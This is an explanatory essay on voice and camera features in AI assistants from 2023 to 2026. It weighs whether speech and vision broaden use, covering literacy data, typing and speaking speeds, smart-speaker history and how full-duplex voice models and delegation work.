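# Speech and vision in AI assistants: whether they bring mass use, and which abilities go unused

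## From typed chat to assistants that hear, see and speak

An AI assistant is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and, in China, ByteDance's Doubao. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people typed to it and read its replies. Since 2023 the major assistants have also accepted speech and pictures and answered aloud, so a user can ask a question while cooking, or point a phone at a crowded cupboard and ask where the paprika is.

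*ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) introduced OpenAI's first speech and image features as "a new, more intuitive type of interface". Since then, some people have made the larger claim that speech and images make assistants usable by nearly everyone in daily life, including the many people who would never learn to write good instructions for a computer. This claim is plausible but hard to check, partly because it mixes what the models can do, what companies offer and what people use.

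### Language models, tokens and modalities

Each assistant uses a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes a stretch of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers set these numbers by running the model over enormous quantities of writing and changing them a little at a time to improve its predictions. They then train the model further on conversations and on judgements of its answers so that it replies usefully. To write a reply, the program picks a next piece, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

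Those pieces are tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark, and developers decide how to divide text into tokens before training the model. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) compares the token counts of one short greeting in twenty languages. Under OpenAI's older division, the greeting took 27 tokens in English, 90 in Hindi and 145 in Gujarati. Because a model generates one token at a time, the Gujarati greeting needed more than five times as many steps as the English one. A newer division cut the counts to 24, 31 and 33. According to *OpenAI chases Her* (2024), from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI had doubled the number of available tokens from about 100,000 to 200,000, so each token can cover more characters.

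A prompt is whatever the user gives the model to work on, which can include a question, instructions, earlier messages and a photograph. The model relies almost entirely on the prompt, its training and anything the assistant's maker adds to the conversation, so two people who want the same thing can get answers of very different quality depending on how they ask.

Researchers compare models by running them on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, appears repeatedly in announcements of voice models. Its scores are good evidence of scientific reasoning but weak evidence of whether a model can help with a practical task such as fixing a dripping tap.

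A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. The usual method is to turn everything into tokens, which Interconnects summarizes as "All information is just tokens". Software cuts a picture into small patches and converts each patch into a token, which goes in the same sequence as the word tokens. Sound is converted similarly. A model trained this way can process the question "what is this?" together with the patches that show the object, and if it also generates sound tokens, it can answer aloud.

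An assistant can talk even if the model that writes its replies works only with text. In a cascaded voice system, one model transcribes the user's speech, a second writes a reply and a third reads it aloud. In a speech-to-speech system, a single model takes in sound and produces sound. The two systems may look identical to a casual user, who taps a button and speaks in both cases.

### From September 2023 to the end of 2026

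People were already used to talking to machines such as Apple's Siri, which dates from 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, from 2014. For most of their history, these assistants matched a spoken command to a limited set of functions, such as setting a timer or playing a song. In 2023, people also became able to speak to a general language model, which could at least attempt to answer anything.

OpenAI demonstrated image input in the spring of 2023 but kept it from the public for some months, the Oman Observer reported in *ChatGPT Can Now Respond With Spoken Words* (2023). OpenAI's researchers worried, among other things, that people would use the tool to identify strangers in photographs. Microsoft added a version based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing chatbot that summer.

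On 25 September 2023 OpenAI announced voice and images for ChatGPT, for paying subscribers first. The voice feature was a cascade in which Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed the user's speech and a new text-to-speech model spoke the reply. The company's examples were nearly all domestic. A user could photograph the fridge and pantry to get ideas for dinner, then ask for a recipe, or help a child with a maths problem by photographing it and circling the question. The assistant could also tell a bedtime story, settle an argument at the table, talk about a landmark or work out why a grill would not start. Popular Science, in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and talk to some users*, described another OpenAI demonstration, in which someone uploads a photo of a bicycle, asks for help lowering the seat and gets step-by-step directions with advice on tools.

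These promises are modest, and it helps that they can be checked. They require no skill with computers beyond taking a photograph. But the same announcement said that ChatGPT transcribed English text in images well and did poorly with some other languages, especially those in non-Roman scripts. OpenAI advised its non-English users against relying on it for that, which left out many people from a feature meant to reach everybody.

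On 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT‑4o, which it had trained as one model across text, images and sound. OpenAI gave its average delay before a spoken reply as 0.32 seconds, similar to the delay in human conversation. The cascade had taken 2.8 seconds with GPT‑3.5 and 5.4 seconds with the stronger GPT‑4. The following day Google showed Project Astra, a similar assistant that could talk about what a camera saw. Interconnects observed that week that the new products were "announced rather than released". Free ChatGPT users did get image input with GPT‑4o, but OpenAI held back the new voice for further safety and engineering work and promised an early version to some subscribers within weeks.

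OpenAI released live video in December 2024, seven months after demonstrating it. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison introduced his chickens to ChatGPT by name, and it could identify each of them later in the conversation (*OpenAI: Voice mode FAQ*). Google demonstrated its own streaming of sound and video that same week. Gemini Live, the spoken mode of Google's assistant, gained access to the phone's camera and screen in 2025 (McNeal, *Google's Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide*, 2026). In China, ByteDance introduced a speech-to-speech model for Doubao in January 2025. ByteDance Seed, the company's research group, reported a delay of about 0.7 seconds for the model itself in *Doubao Realtime Voice Model* (2025).

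In 2026 the main novelty was full duplex, the ability to listen and speak at the same time. Earlier assistants had taken turns with the user. The laboratory Kyutai had released a full-duplex speech model, Moshi, in 2024, well before most people could try one. ByteDance Seed announced on 9 April 2026 that it had released its own version to everyone on the Doubao app (*Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM*, 2026). On 8 July, OpenAI began replacing the voice in ChatGPT with a full-duplex model (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026).

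GPT‑Live also passes hard questions to a stronger model in the background. Delegation, as this is known, greatly improved its answers. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT‑Live‑1 scored 84.2 percent on GPQA, a set of science questions, at its highest reasoning setting, while the voice model it replaced scored 45.3 percent. People who talked to ChatGPT before July were therefore using a voice model much weaker at science.

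ByteDance then added vision in August, when it gave all Doubao users SeedRealtime, a model that processes video and sound continuously while it speaks. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a museum visitor asks for a reminder when a certain bronze comes into view, and the assistant speaks up when the camera pans across it.

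By the end of 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini Live and Doubao all offered some form of both speech and live camera, though their strengths differed. Google had moved Gemini Live to a new model in September (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*) and was expanding the tasks it could do for users. They could sort email by voice or, with an expensive enough subscription, hand over a job that runs for days, according to Joshi (2026) in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*. In October Google added Guided Vision, which describes what the camera sees to blind and low-vision users and tells them how to re-aim it. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, says it can help with things like small labels, appliance controls and dropped earbuds, but warns readers not to rely on it to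 detect obstacles.

ByteDance also had domestic competitors developing full-duplex systems, including Tencent and Alibaba, according to the Chinese technology journalist 钟 in *字节SeedRealtime上线* (2026). The technology spread beyond the big assistants' own apps when OpenAI opened its model to outside developers in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026) and ByteDance did the same with SeedRealtime on 19 November. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) lists SeedRealtime's intended uses as voice assistants, smart devices, companion apps and customer service in *豆包实时音视频通话模型SeedRealtime 1.0 API上线，支持多模态信息流实时交互* (2026).

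### Ability, product and use

Several times in this history, a company demonstrated a feature months before releasing it to the public. The delay is one sign of a more general gap, which a household task can illustrate. Suppose someone has bought an espresso machine they do not understand and wants an assistant to watch and talk them through the steps while their hands are busy.

A model can do this, at least under favourable conditions. In another ByteDance Seed demonstration, a user tips whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter holder, and SeedRealtime interrupts to say that they need grinding first. After the coffee has run, it judges the colour of the foam and the amount in the cup and suggests shortening the next run by two or three seconds. But the company chose the example, and one demonstration does not show how often the advice would be right in an ordinary kitchen.

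In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* described two voice options. The newer one, Live, had full-duplex speech, meaning it could listen while it spoke. It could not receive video, but the user could attach a still photograph and carry on talking. The older one, Advanced, accepted live video, but only in the phone apps and for eligible subscribers, and it used the older, turn-based voice. ChatGPT users therefore could not combine live video with full-duplex speech. OpenAI had said in July that it was working to bring video to the new voice "soon".

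Price limits access further. Plus subscribers get three hours of Live in any 24-hour period, subscribers to the $200 monthly plan have no fixed limit, and people on the free plan get limited access to a different version of the model. OpenAI describes Live as mainly for one-to-one conversation and warns that it may answer when people are speaking to one another. In the dinner-table argument of 2023, one person could still ask it the question, but the others would need to stay quiet.

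People who have access to live video may still not use it. Suppose the owner of the espresso machine pays for ChatGPT and is eligible for live video. Live is the default on the paid personal plans, so the owner has to open the settings, switch to Advanced, start a conversation and press the camera button. Someone who has never looked in that menu could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT cannot watch live video. Others will know about the camera but prefer to read the printed manual or ask a relative.

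Companies publish less about how many people use speech and vision than about their models. OpenAI said in July that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, but that figure includes people who only dictate text, and the company gave no separate number for the camera. Google's figure gives a better idea of how many people leave speech unused. Joshi, who directs the Gemini Live product, wrote in August that 63 percent of users talk to Gemini out loud. That is a high share for a new feature, but more than a third of users still do not speak to Gemini, although Google has spent years developing its ability to process speech.

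## Why speech and images are expected to bring in more users

Anyone with a phone can already ask a language model a question by typing, so it is not obvious why a microphone and a camera should bring in many more people. The companies and commentators who expect this seldom set out their reasoning in full. Pieced together, their argument is roughly that talking and taking photographs are less work than typing, and that people can also ask things they could not have put in writing. They also expect the answers to be no worse than those people would get by typing, and expect people to find out what the assistant can do for them and then come back.

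Speech and images can make an assistant easier to use, but people may still not think to use it. For example, a tenant with a broken boiler can describe the problem aloud, which is easier than typing unless builders are drilling in the next room. The tenant can also photograph the control panel instead of having to name the parts, though the assistant may misread the photograph. But a tenant who has only ever asked an assistant for recipes may never think to ask about a boiler. Even if the tenant does ask and the advice works, they may ring a plumber next winter out of habit.

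These failures compound. If four in five of the people who reach each step get past it, only about a third get past all five. Making questions effortless to ask would raise that share to 41 percent, which is a worthwhile gain, but most people would still drop out at one of the other steps.

### The articulation barrier

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2023) made the best-known argument that writing keeps people from using AI assistants, in *The Articulation Barrier*. He argued that assistants like ChatGPT require users to describe what they want in clear prose, a skill many people lack. He estimated that half the population of rich countries cannot write well enough to use ChatGPT well. He expected fewer than 20 percent to manage advanced use, and his best guess was 10 percent. He suggested that academics and journalists had overlooked the problem because they write for a living.

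Nielsen found no large international study of writing, so used reading tests instead, on the reasonable assumption that writing is harder. The tests come from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey sorts people aged 16 to 65 into six levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. Nielsen counted everyone at Level 2 or lower as having low literacy.

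The data support the figure under that definition. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* puts 8.9 percent of adults below Level 1, 17.1 percent at Level 1 and 31.4 percent at Level 2, for a total of 57 percent below Level 3. The National Center for Education Statistics' *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) reports that 44 percent of U.S. adults reached Level 3 or above in 2023, which leaves 56 percent below it. That share was 52 percent in 2017.

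Nielsen's cutoff of Level 3 is too high. The OECD calls only the bottom 26 percent of adults low-performing, meaning those at Level 1 or below. Adults at Level 2 can find and understand information in longer texts, paraphrase it and follow fairly lengthy instructions. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* groups Levels 2 and 3 together as medium skills. By the OECD's count, 60 percent of adults with a tertiary education reach Level 3, so Nielsen's definition would put the other 40 percent in the half who supposedly cannot write to ChatGPT. It is hard to believe that these graduates could not write a message about a boiler, which needs three or four plain sentences and little punctuation.

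So a quarter is a safer estimate than a half for the share of people whom text itself is likely to hold back, and even that is a guess about writing based on evidence about reading. Some of these people would need more than voice input. Adults below Level 1 can judge single sentences and mostly manage short, simple paragraphs, so they would still struggle if they asked a question aloud and got three dense paragraphs on a screen.

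Part of the problem is knowing what one wants in enough detail, which is about as hard whether one speaks or writes. One of Nielsen's examples is a department head who tells the IT staff what software the department needs and almost never gets it. Nielsen returned to the subject in a 2026 essay with the example "Plan my Chicago trip". Spoken or typed, that request leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move and whether the assistant may buy tickets or only suggest them. A good assistant would ask about these, but it could ask in writing too.

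In *Intent by Discovery* (2026), Nielsen names voice and camera input, along with text and whatever is on the user's screen, as ways to overcome the barrier. In 2023, Nielsen's best guess was a mix of prompts and ordinary buttons, which show people what they can ask for. The camera seems the stronger of the newer suggestions, because some things are hard for anyone to put into words. Nielsen's example is the shape of an object. A tenant who has never heard of a filling loop, the small hose that tops up a boiler's water, can photograph it and ask what it is.

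### Price, presence and voice as the main interface

On the day OpenAI announced GPT‑4o in May 2024, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, argued in the newsletter One Useful Thing that several changes, including lower prices, higher speed, voice and vision, were leading towards AI that is "more present and more naturally connected to human systems and processes". Mollick saw them leading eventually to AI as a coworker, friend and "ubiquitous presence".

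Mollick's evidence was mostly about price. When Mollick asked audiences who had used ChatGPT, nearly every hand went up, but at most 5 percent of the hands stayed up for GPT‑4, which then cost $20 a month. Mollick thought GPT‑4o would probably have its biggest effect because OpenAI was making it free. Mollick had less evidence about voice and vision, and acknowledged having seen only OpenAI's demonstrations.

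AI can also become more ubiquitous in this sense without reaching new people. Someone who types to ChatGPT ten times a day might start talking to it another twenty times while driving and cooking, which would make AI much more present in that person's life.

OpenAI's hopes for voice in 2026 have the same ambiguity. Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT Voice product, said it could become "kind of the primary interface to computing", according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*. Voice costs more to run than text because it uses more tokens, but OpenAI said the cost had fallen far enough to give the new models to free users. However, the company's main example of what comes next, as Fortune (2026) reported it, is a business traveller who asks ChatGPT to check a calendar for conflicts, search an inbox for flight changes and prepare notes for meetings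 while making coffee. This person already has a connected calendar and inbox and delegates work to software, so the example shows heavier use by the sort of person who already uses ChatGPT.

Amazon makes the claim about new users more directly. In October 2026 it launched Alexa+, a generative AI version of its Alexa assistant, in Japan. At the launch event, Amazon's regional manager Gianmaria Visconti said that most AI requires people to take out a phone, tap the screen and open an app, which does not suit everybody in a household. With speech alone, Visconti said, a child could get help with homework and an older person could check on medication (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026).

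### How much time speech saves

Speed is the easiest part of the argument to check, because psychologists and computer scientists have measured how fast people type, talk and read. Suppose a user asks a 60-word question and gets a 150-word reply. People type about 36 words a minute on a phone, speak and listen at about 150, and read silently at 238. Excluding the assistant's response time, the four combinations of typing or speaking the question and reading or hearing the reply take the following times.

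| Method | Asking | Taking in the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and listen | 100 s | 60 s | 160 s |
| Type and read | 100 s | 38 s | 138 s |
| Speak and listen | 24 s | 60 s | 84 s |
| Speak and read | 24 s | 38 s | 62 s |

Speaking the question takes 76 seconds less than typing it, but listening to the answer takes 22 seconds longer than reading it. People who read comfortably and can look at a screen are therefore quickest when they speak the question and read the answer.

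The typing rate is from *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* by Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), who recorded 37,370 volunteers copying sentences on a typing-test website. They averaged 36.2 words a minute, counting every five characters as a word. The volunteers' average age was 24, and visitors to such a site are probably keen on typing, but a smaller group matched to the American population by age, sex and type of phone typed at almost the same speed. Volunteers in their fifties typed 26 words a minute, so they would need 137 seconds for the question instead of 100. Speech therefore saves the most time for older users, which is some support for the idea that it brings in more users.

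*Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) reports that people entered 153 words a minute in English by speaking and 52 on a phone keyboard. In Mandarin, the speeds were 123 and 43. The 48 participants were all students, sitting in a quiet room, and the speech recogniser belonged to Baidu, where two of the five authors worked at the time. Dictation left slightly more mistakes in the finished text, 1.3 percent against 0.8. Even these fast typists would have needed 69 seconds to type the 60-word question, so they would have saved time by speaking.

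In both experiments, people copied text that someone else had written, but a person with a broken boiler has to work out what to say. Ruan and colleagues chose copying to find the upper limit of each method. They cite an older study in which people dictated 13.6 words a minute when copying but 7.8 when composing. They also cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that speaking draws on the same mental resources as solving problems. In *Say What?* (2026), a study of students who could type or speak their instructions to a programming assistant, one student wrote, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed". Adding a minute of thinking to each row of the table reduces the time saved by speaking and reading, compared with typing and reading, from 55 percent to 38 percent.

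The length of the reply also changes the result. Each word of a question takes about 1.27 seconds longer to type than to say, and each word of a reply takes about 0.15 seconds longer to hear than to read. So an all-speech exchange stops being faster than typing and reading once the reply is about eight and a half times as long as the question. That is more than 500 words for a 60-word question, which is unusual, but only 86 words for a ten-word question, and many ten-word questions get longer replies.

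Most assistants deal with this by saying less. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares replies from four assistants and finds that Gemini's spoken replies had a median length of 44 words, about a ninth of the roughly 400 it wrote in text. Grok's spoken replies were also about a ninth as long as its written ones, and Claude's were about a third as long. ChatGPT's were nearly the same length, at 113 words spoken and 118 written. Gemini's 44 words take 18 seconds to hear, but the listener saves time partly by getting less than the written reply provides.

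The reading rate comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which averaged results from 190 studies. Most adults read English non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, and older people and second-language readers are slower. A reader at 175 words a minute takes 51 seconds to read the 150-word reply. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, and at the top of that range the same reply takes 50 seconds to hear, so slow readers lose no time by listening. Faster speech could make listening quicker for everyone, since studies cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, though few would want to hear a recipe at that pace.

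Text has another advantage, regardless of speed. Brysbaert points out that readers set their own pace and can reread a sentence, while listeners have little control over either. Readers can also scan a text for particular words, at 650 words a minute by one estimate Brysbaert quotes. At that rate, someone who only wants the oven temperature could search the whole reply in 14 seconds.

OpenAI has moved toward pairing speech with text and images. ChatGPT used to switch to a separate full-screen display when a user started talking. According to Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Voice Now Works Inside Chats With Real-Time Responses*, an update put voice inside the ordinary chat, where the reply also appears as text with any maps or pictures. In July 2026 OpenAI added visual cards for things like weather and sports. The text and images don't help someone who is kneading dough with their phone across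 the kitchen. That person needs a spoken answer, even though reading is 22 seconds faster.

Photographs save time too. If 40 of the 60 words only describe the boiler's control panel, a picture can replace them. Typing the other 20 words takes 33 seconds. Allowing five seconds for taking the picture and 38 for reading the reply, the total is 76 seconds, slightly less than for a fully spoken conversation. When a problem can be photographed, people can therefore get much of the time saving without speaking.

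### What people did with the first voice assistants

Tens of millions of homes had cheap, hands-free smart speakers before ChatGPT existed. If ease of asking were enough to increase use, the owners of these speakers should have found more and more to ask.

Early owners of smart speakers used them often but for only a few things, mostly playing music. Mozilla describes a study in which Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan, with researchers from Mozilla and Yahoo, collected the complete logs of 170 people who owned Amazon Alexa or Google Home devices between 2015 and 2017. The logs held 259,164 commands, and Alexa users gave about 18 commands on each day they used it. On both devices, the three largest categories were music, searches such as converting units while cooking, and control of lights and other household equipment.

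Amazon's internal documents, which Bloomberg Businessweek obtained in 2021, gave a similar picture. Most owners used only three voice functions, Tech Monitor reported, namely playing music, setting timers and turning on lights. Most also found half the features they would ever use within three hours of switching the device on. In some years 15 to 25 percent of new users had stopped using Alexa by their second week, according to Anand (2021), in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?*

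Amazon disputed this account. It told the trade publication Voicebot, for *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021), that the three-hour figure dated from 2016 and no longer held, and that the vast majority of customers were still active after a month. Amazon also said that shopping, calls and streaming video were popular, although Voicebot's own surveys had repeatedly found timers, music and basic questions to be far more common uses. Losing 15 to 25 percent of users also means keeping 75 to 85 percent, which is better than many apps manage. The early assistants got people to come back but struggled to get them to try anything new.

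Thurrott's *Amazon Alexa Has an Engagement Problem* reports that 74 percent of people with a screen-equipped Alexa device used it at least once a week, compared with 56 to 66 percent for the plain speakers, which can only answer aloud. This fits the arithmetic on reading and listening, but people who pay extra for a screen may be keener to use the device anyway.

Defenders of voice can reasonably reply that the old assistants lacked a capable model. One person Ammari interviewed had to say "turn the kitchen light off" to a smart speaker in the kitchen, because "turn the light off" did not work. Between 11 and 17 percent of the log entries were commands that the device failed to recognize or background talk that it mistook for a command. Given these failures, it made sense for users to stick to music and timers.

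The weak-model explanation arguably also applies to ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a model from the GPT‑4o era until July 2026 (Willison, 2026). Alexa+ should be a clearer test because it puts a modern model into speakers people already own. Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that it is now free to all Amazon Prime members in the United States. If the weak model was the problem, the share of commands that go to music and lights should fall. At the Japanese launch, Amazon still measured a year's use by hours of music (520 million) and smart-home actions (2.6 billion), but those figures are for the old Alexa.

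### What a better model does not fix

A stronger model does not make talking to a phone in public more comfortable. Someone who would type a question about a rash, a debt or a failing marriage on a bus is unlikely to say it aloud. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier review in which users objected to speech input because it lacked privacy in social settings. Privacy can be a problem at home too. Several people in Ammari's study worried that the speaker was always listening, and one reported that visiting in-laws were "mortified" by it. Amazon named privacy as a major obstacle to growth in its own documents. According to Axios, OpenAI keeps voice recordings for 30 days unless users delete them sooner, and trains on them only with permission.

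Noise is at least partly an engineering problem. ChatGPT's previous voice mode could mistake a passing car for the end of the user's turn. OpenAI reports that the new one is better at ignoring traffic and other people's conversations, but loud noise such as nearby drilling may still disrupt it.

Mistakes are harder to handle in speech than in text. The students in *Say What?* named the chance to review and edit a prompt before sending it as a major advantage of typing. Some felt that if they had to edit the text anyway, they might as well type it all, while others liked to talk through a rough idea and then tidy it up on the keyboard. An unedited spoken request can also get a worse answer. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that casual spoken phrasing lowered small models' accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Mistakes in the assistant's answer are also harder to catch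 when it is spoken, because a cook can't look back at a wrong quantity and compare it with the packet, as they could with a written recipe.

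## How a spoken conversation with a model works

Some common complaints about voice assistants, such as that they cut people off or answer after an awkward silence, have more to do with how the assistant handles sound than with how much its model knows. OpenAI has used three designs since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 ChatGPT's settings still offered all three, called Standard, Advanced and Live.

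Suppose a tenant says, "My boiler's showing a code, it's", bends down for 1.2 seconds to read the display, and continues, "F22. Is it safe to leave it on?" The tenant sounds worried, and a flatmate is talking in the background. Each design handles this differently.

### Three models in a row

In a cascaded voice system, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, and the language model receives only the transcript, as though the user had typed the question. Any text model can work this way, so this was the first design that let people talk to OpenAI's strongest models.

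The language model gets the same words whether the tenant is frightened or idly curious. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), OpenAI's account of its newest voice system, lists tone and pacing among the cues that cascades ignored. Transcription errors also carry through to the answer. If the recogniser writes "F20", the rest of the system will explain the wrong fault with no sign of doubt. If the flatmate talks over the tenant, the transcript may mix their words.

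Each stage also has to wait for the one before it. The figures below are illustrative and only show how the delays add up.

| Stage | Illustrative delay |
|---|---|
| Silence before the system decides the tenant has finished | 0.7 s |
| Finishing the transcript | 0.3 s |
| Writing the first few words of the reply | 0.6 s |
| Turning those words into sound | 0.3 s |
| Sending sound over the network | 0.1 s |
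| Total | 2.0 s |

The delay is measured only up to the first sound because the system can prepare the rest of the reply while the beginning plays. In ordinary conversation, the gap between speakers is about a fifth of a second, so this cascade takes ten times as long. People reply that quickly because they anticipate the end of the other person's sentence and start preparing an answer before the sentence is over.

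OpenAI's original cascade was slower still, averaging 2.8 seconds with GPT‑3.5 and 5.4 with GPT‑4. If the other stages took equally long in both versions, the larger language model accounts for the extra 2.6 seconds. A faster language model would shorten the delay considerably, but the wait for silence would remain, and the wait shown in the table is more than three times the human gap.

### Waiting for silence

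The system waits because it must work out whether the tenant has finished, which is called turn detection. The simplest rule is to end the turn after a fixed length of silence. With a threshold of 0.7 seconds, the system ends the turn while the tenant is still bending down. The model receives "My boiler's showing a code, it's" and asks which code, just as the tenant says "F22". A threshold of 1.3 seconds would be long enough for this pause, but the assistant would then take 2.6 seconds to reply to everything, even "thanks".

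No fixed threshold solves both problems, because people often pause longer in the middle of a sentence than between turns. The risk of interruption grows with the length of the question. If one pause in ten exceeds the threshold, a question with three pauses has a 27 percent chance of being cut off, and one with six pauses has a 47 percent chance. People who search for words or speak a second language tend to pause more, so a fixed threshold works worst for some of the people voice is supposed to help.

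A better detector can also use the words and the intonation. The words should make it clear that a question stopping at "it's" is unfinished. But the tenant could add "overnight" after "Is it safe to leave it on?", so even a complete sentence doesn't show that the speaker has finished. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), who built a system for coordinating voice models, also argue in *Jarvis* that words alone do not distinguish a finished request from a pause.

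Uberti and Malkani describe OpenAI's earlier turn detectors, which detected when the user had finished speaking, as "tiny models" that cut the user off if they triggered too soon and delayed the reply if they triggered too late. The much larger language model could start work only after the detector triggered. A button that the user holds down while speaking would remove the need for a detector, but it would be little use to someone with wet hands.

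### One model that takes turns

ChatGPT's second design, Advanced, is a speech-to-speech model, so the model that composes the answer receives the worried tone of the tenant's voice and can also control how the answer sounds.

Removing the transcript and the separate reading voice saves time too. OpenAI reports an average response time of 0.32 seconds for GPT‑4o, which is close to the human gap but probably leaves out the wait for silence, since even a half-second threshold would be longer than that. Adding the 0.7-second wait from the table brings the tenant's total to about a second, half as long as with the cascade but still about five times the human gap.

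The model still has to wait for a turn detector, and OpenAI acknowledges that even a brief pause could make this design interrupt the user. Overlapping speech also causes trouble. While the assistant explains the code, the tenant may say "mm-hm" to show that they are following, without wanting to speak. Linguists call this a backchannel. A turn-based system has to either treat the sound as a new turn or ignore it, and if it treats it as a new turn, the assistant stops mid-explanation.

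A single model also has to reason while the user waits. In May 2026, OpenAI offered developers a newer model of this kind, GPT‑Realtime‑2. Developers can choose how much it reasons before answering, and *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the default is low, to limit the delay. That default may be too low for some questions, such as whether a boiler is safe.

### Listening and speaking at the same time

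A full-duplex model keeps taking in sound while it speaks, so it does not need a separate detector to trigger its replies. Kyutai's Moshi, from 2024, is an early example whose workings are public. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), every 80 milliseconds Moshi processes streams of the user's sound, its own sound and the text of what it is saying. It predicts the next piece of text first, then eight sound tokens to go with it. When it is not speaking, it produces silence.

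Moshi generates eight sound tokens per step, or 100 a second. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says two or three words in a second, which helps explain why speech takes so much more computing than text.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Moshi's delay before replying as 160 milliseconds in theory and 200 in practice, the same as the gap between human speakers. To keep up with the conversation, Moshi has to finish each step in 80 milliseconds, which limits how large the model can be. Its main part has 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues argue that models with a few billion parameters cannot keep pace with speech while also supplying the tools, long-term memory and multi-step reasoning that users want.

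Full-duplex models are not always fast, either. In a comparison in *D2* (2026), the full-duplex model BayLing-Duplex took an average of 5.57 seconds to start replying, longer than ChatGPT's old GPT‑4 cascade. In about one case in seven, it did not take its turn.

### How GPT‑Live works

GPT‑Live gets around the limit on size by delegating work to a frontier model in the background, meaning one of the strongest models OpenAI has at the time. At launch this was GPT‑5.5.

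The voice model chooses what to do many times a second. OpenAI lists the options as speaking, continuing to listen, pausing, interrupting and using a tool. While the tenant bends down, the model can keep listening, because the unfinished sentence and the tone of voice can suggest that the tenant has more to say. If the model starts speaking too early, it can stop as soon as the tenant says "F22". OpenAI has not published the model's architecture or how long each step takes.

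Wang and colleagues describe an open system in more detail. Their voice model processes sound one second at a time. After each second, it computes a probability for each of three actions: keep listening, answer directly or delegate. It answers or delegates only if that action's probability reaches 80 percent, and otherwise keeps listening. In tests on new kinds of conversation, it took the right action at the right time in 162 of 164 cases. However, the researchers trained it mainly on synthesised speech, so it may make more mistakes in real kitchens.

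Once the tenant has finished, GPT‑Live can say that it is looking up the code, hand the question to the stronger model and keep talking. This handoff may lose some of what the speech-to-speech design gained. OpenAI describes the stronger model in the developers' version as a text model, so it would work from the tenant's words and not their voice. The voice model can still use the tenant's tone when it delivers the answer.

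According to Uberti and Malkani, OpenAI keeps this extra work from holding up the speech by sending sound between the phone and the voice model on its own path, separate from delegation and tools. A slow web search therefore can't make the voice stutter, though its own result may be late. OpenAI also rewrote the software that delivers the sound, and at least 95 percent of deliveries on the new system were as smooth as the typical delivery on the old one. If data arrives late, the phone can stretch the sound slightly to cover the gap, then speed it up to return to real time.

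When a voice session begins, the server also opens a session with the frontier model and has it process the beginning of the conversation before anyone asks a hard question. The server keeps that session ready until the call ends. This shortens the wait, but the tenant will still notice if the search takes half a minute, because the voice model, Uberti and Malkani write, "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response".

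Long conversations create another problem, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text and sound at once. The server therefore has to shorten the earlier part of the conversation from time to time. The model can then no longer use the calculations it had stored for the conversation, and redoing them takes time. OpenAI leaves the original copy of the model talking while a second copy loads the shortened conversation and catches up. The server then switches to the second copy, and the user should hear no pause.

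OpenAI also reduced the time needed to start a call. The standard method for live sound on the internet needs six round trips between the phone and the server before the call can begin, and the new method needs one. If each round trip takes a tenth of a second, that saves half a second.

The chat on the screen has to be divided into turns, even when the spoken conversation isn't. The server uses partial transcripts and timing to guess whose turn it is, and it can revise the newest message until the guess is reliable. As with the old turn detector, timing is a tradeoff, since deciding too early breaks the transcript into fragments and deciding too late delays it. But a wrong guess now affects only the written record, which is much less disruptive than an interruption.

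Safety checks have to run during the conversation, because the assistant cannot take back what it has said aloud. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

### When the user changes the question

Delegation brings a new kind of mistake, which can happen even when both models do their own jobs well. Suppose GPT‑Live has started looking up F22 when the tenant says, "Sorry, it's F28." The stronger model may already be working on the wrong code, and its answer could arrive after the correction.

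Wang and colleagues identify several problems of this sort. In one example, a user planning a game night has asked for both a browser game and a snack budget. When the user says "make it sixty dollars", the assistant changes the game. An assistant may also record an answer as delivered even though the user cut it off halfway.

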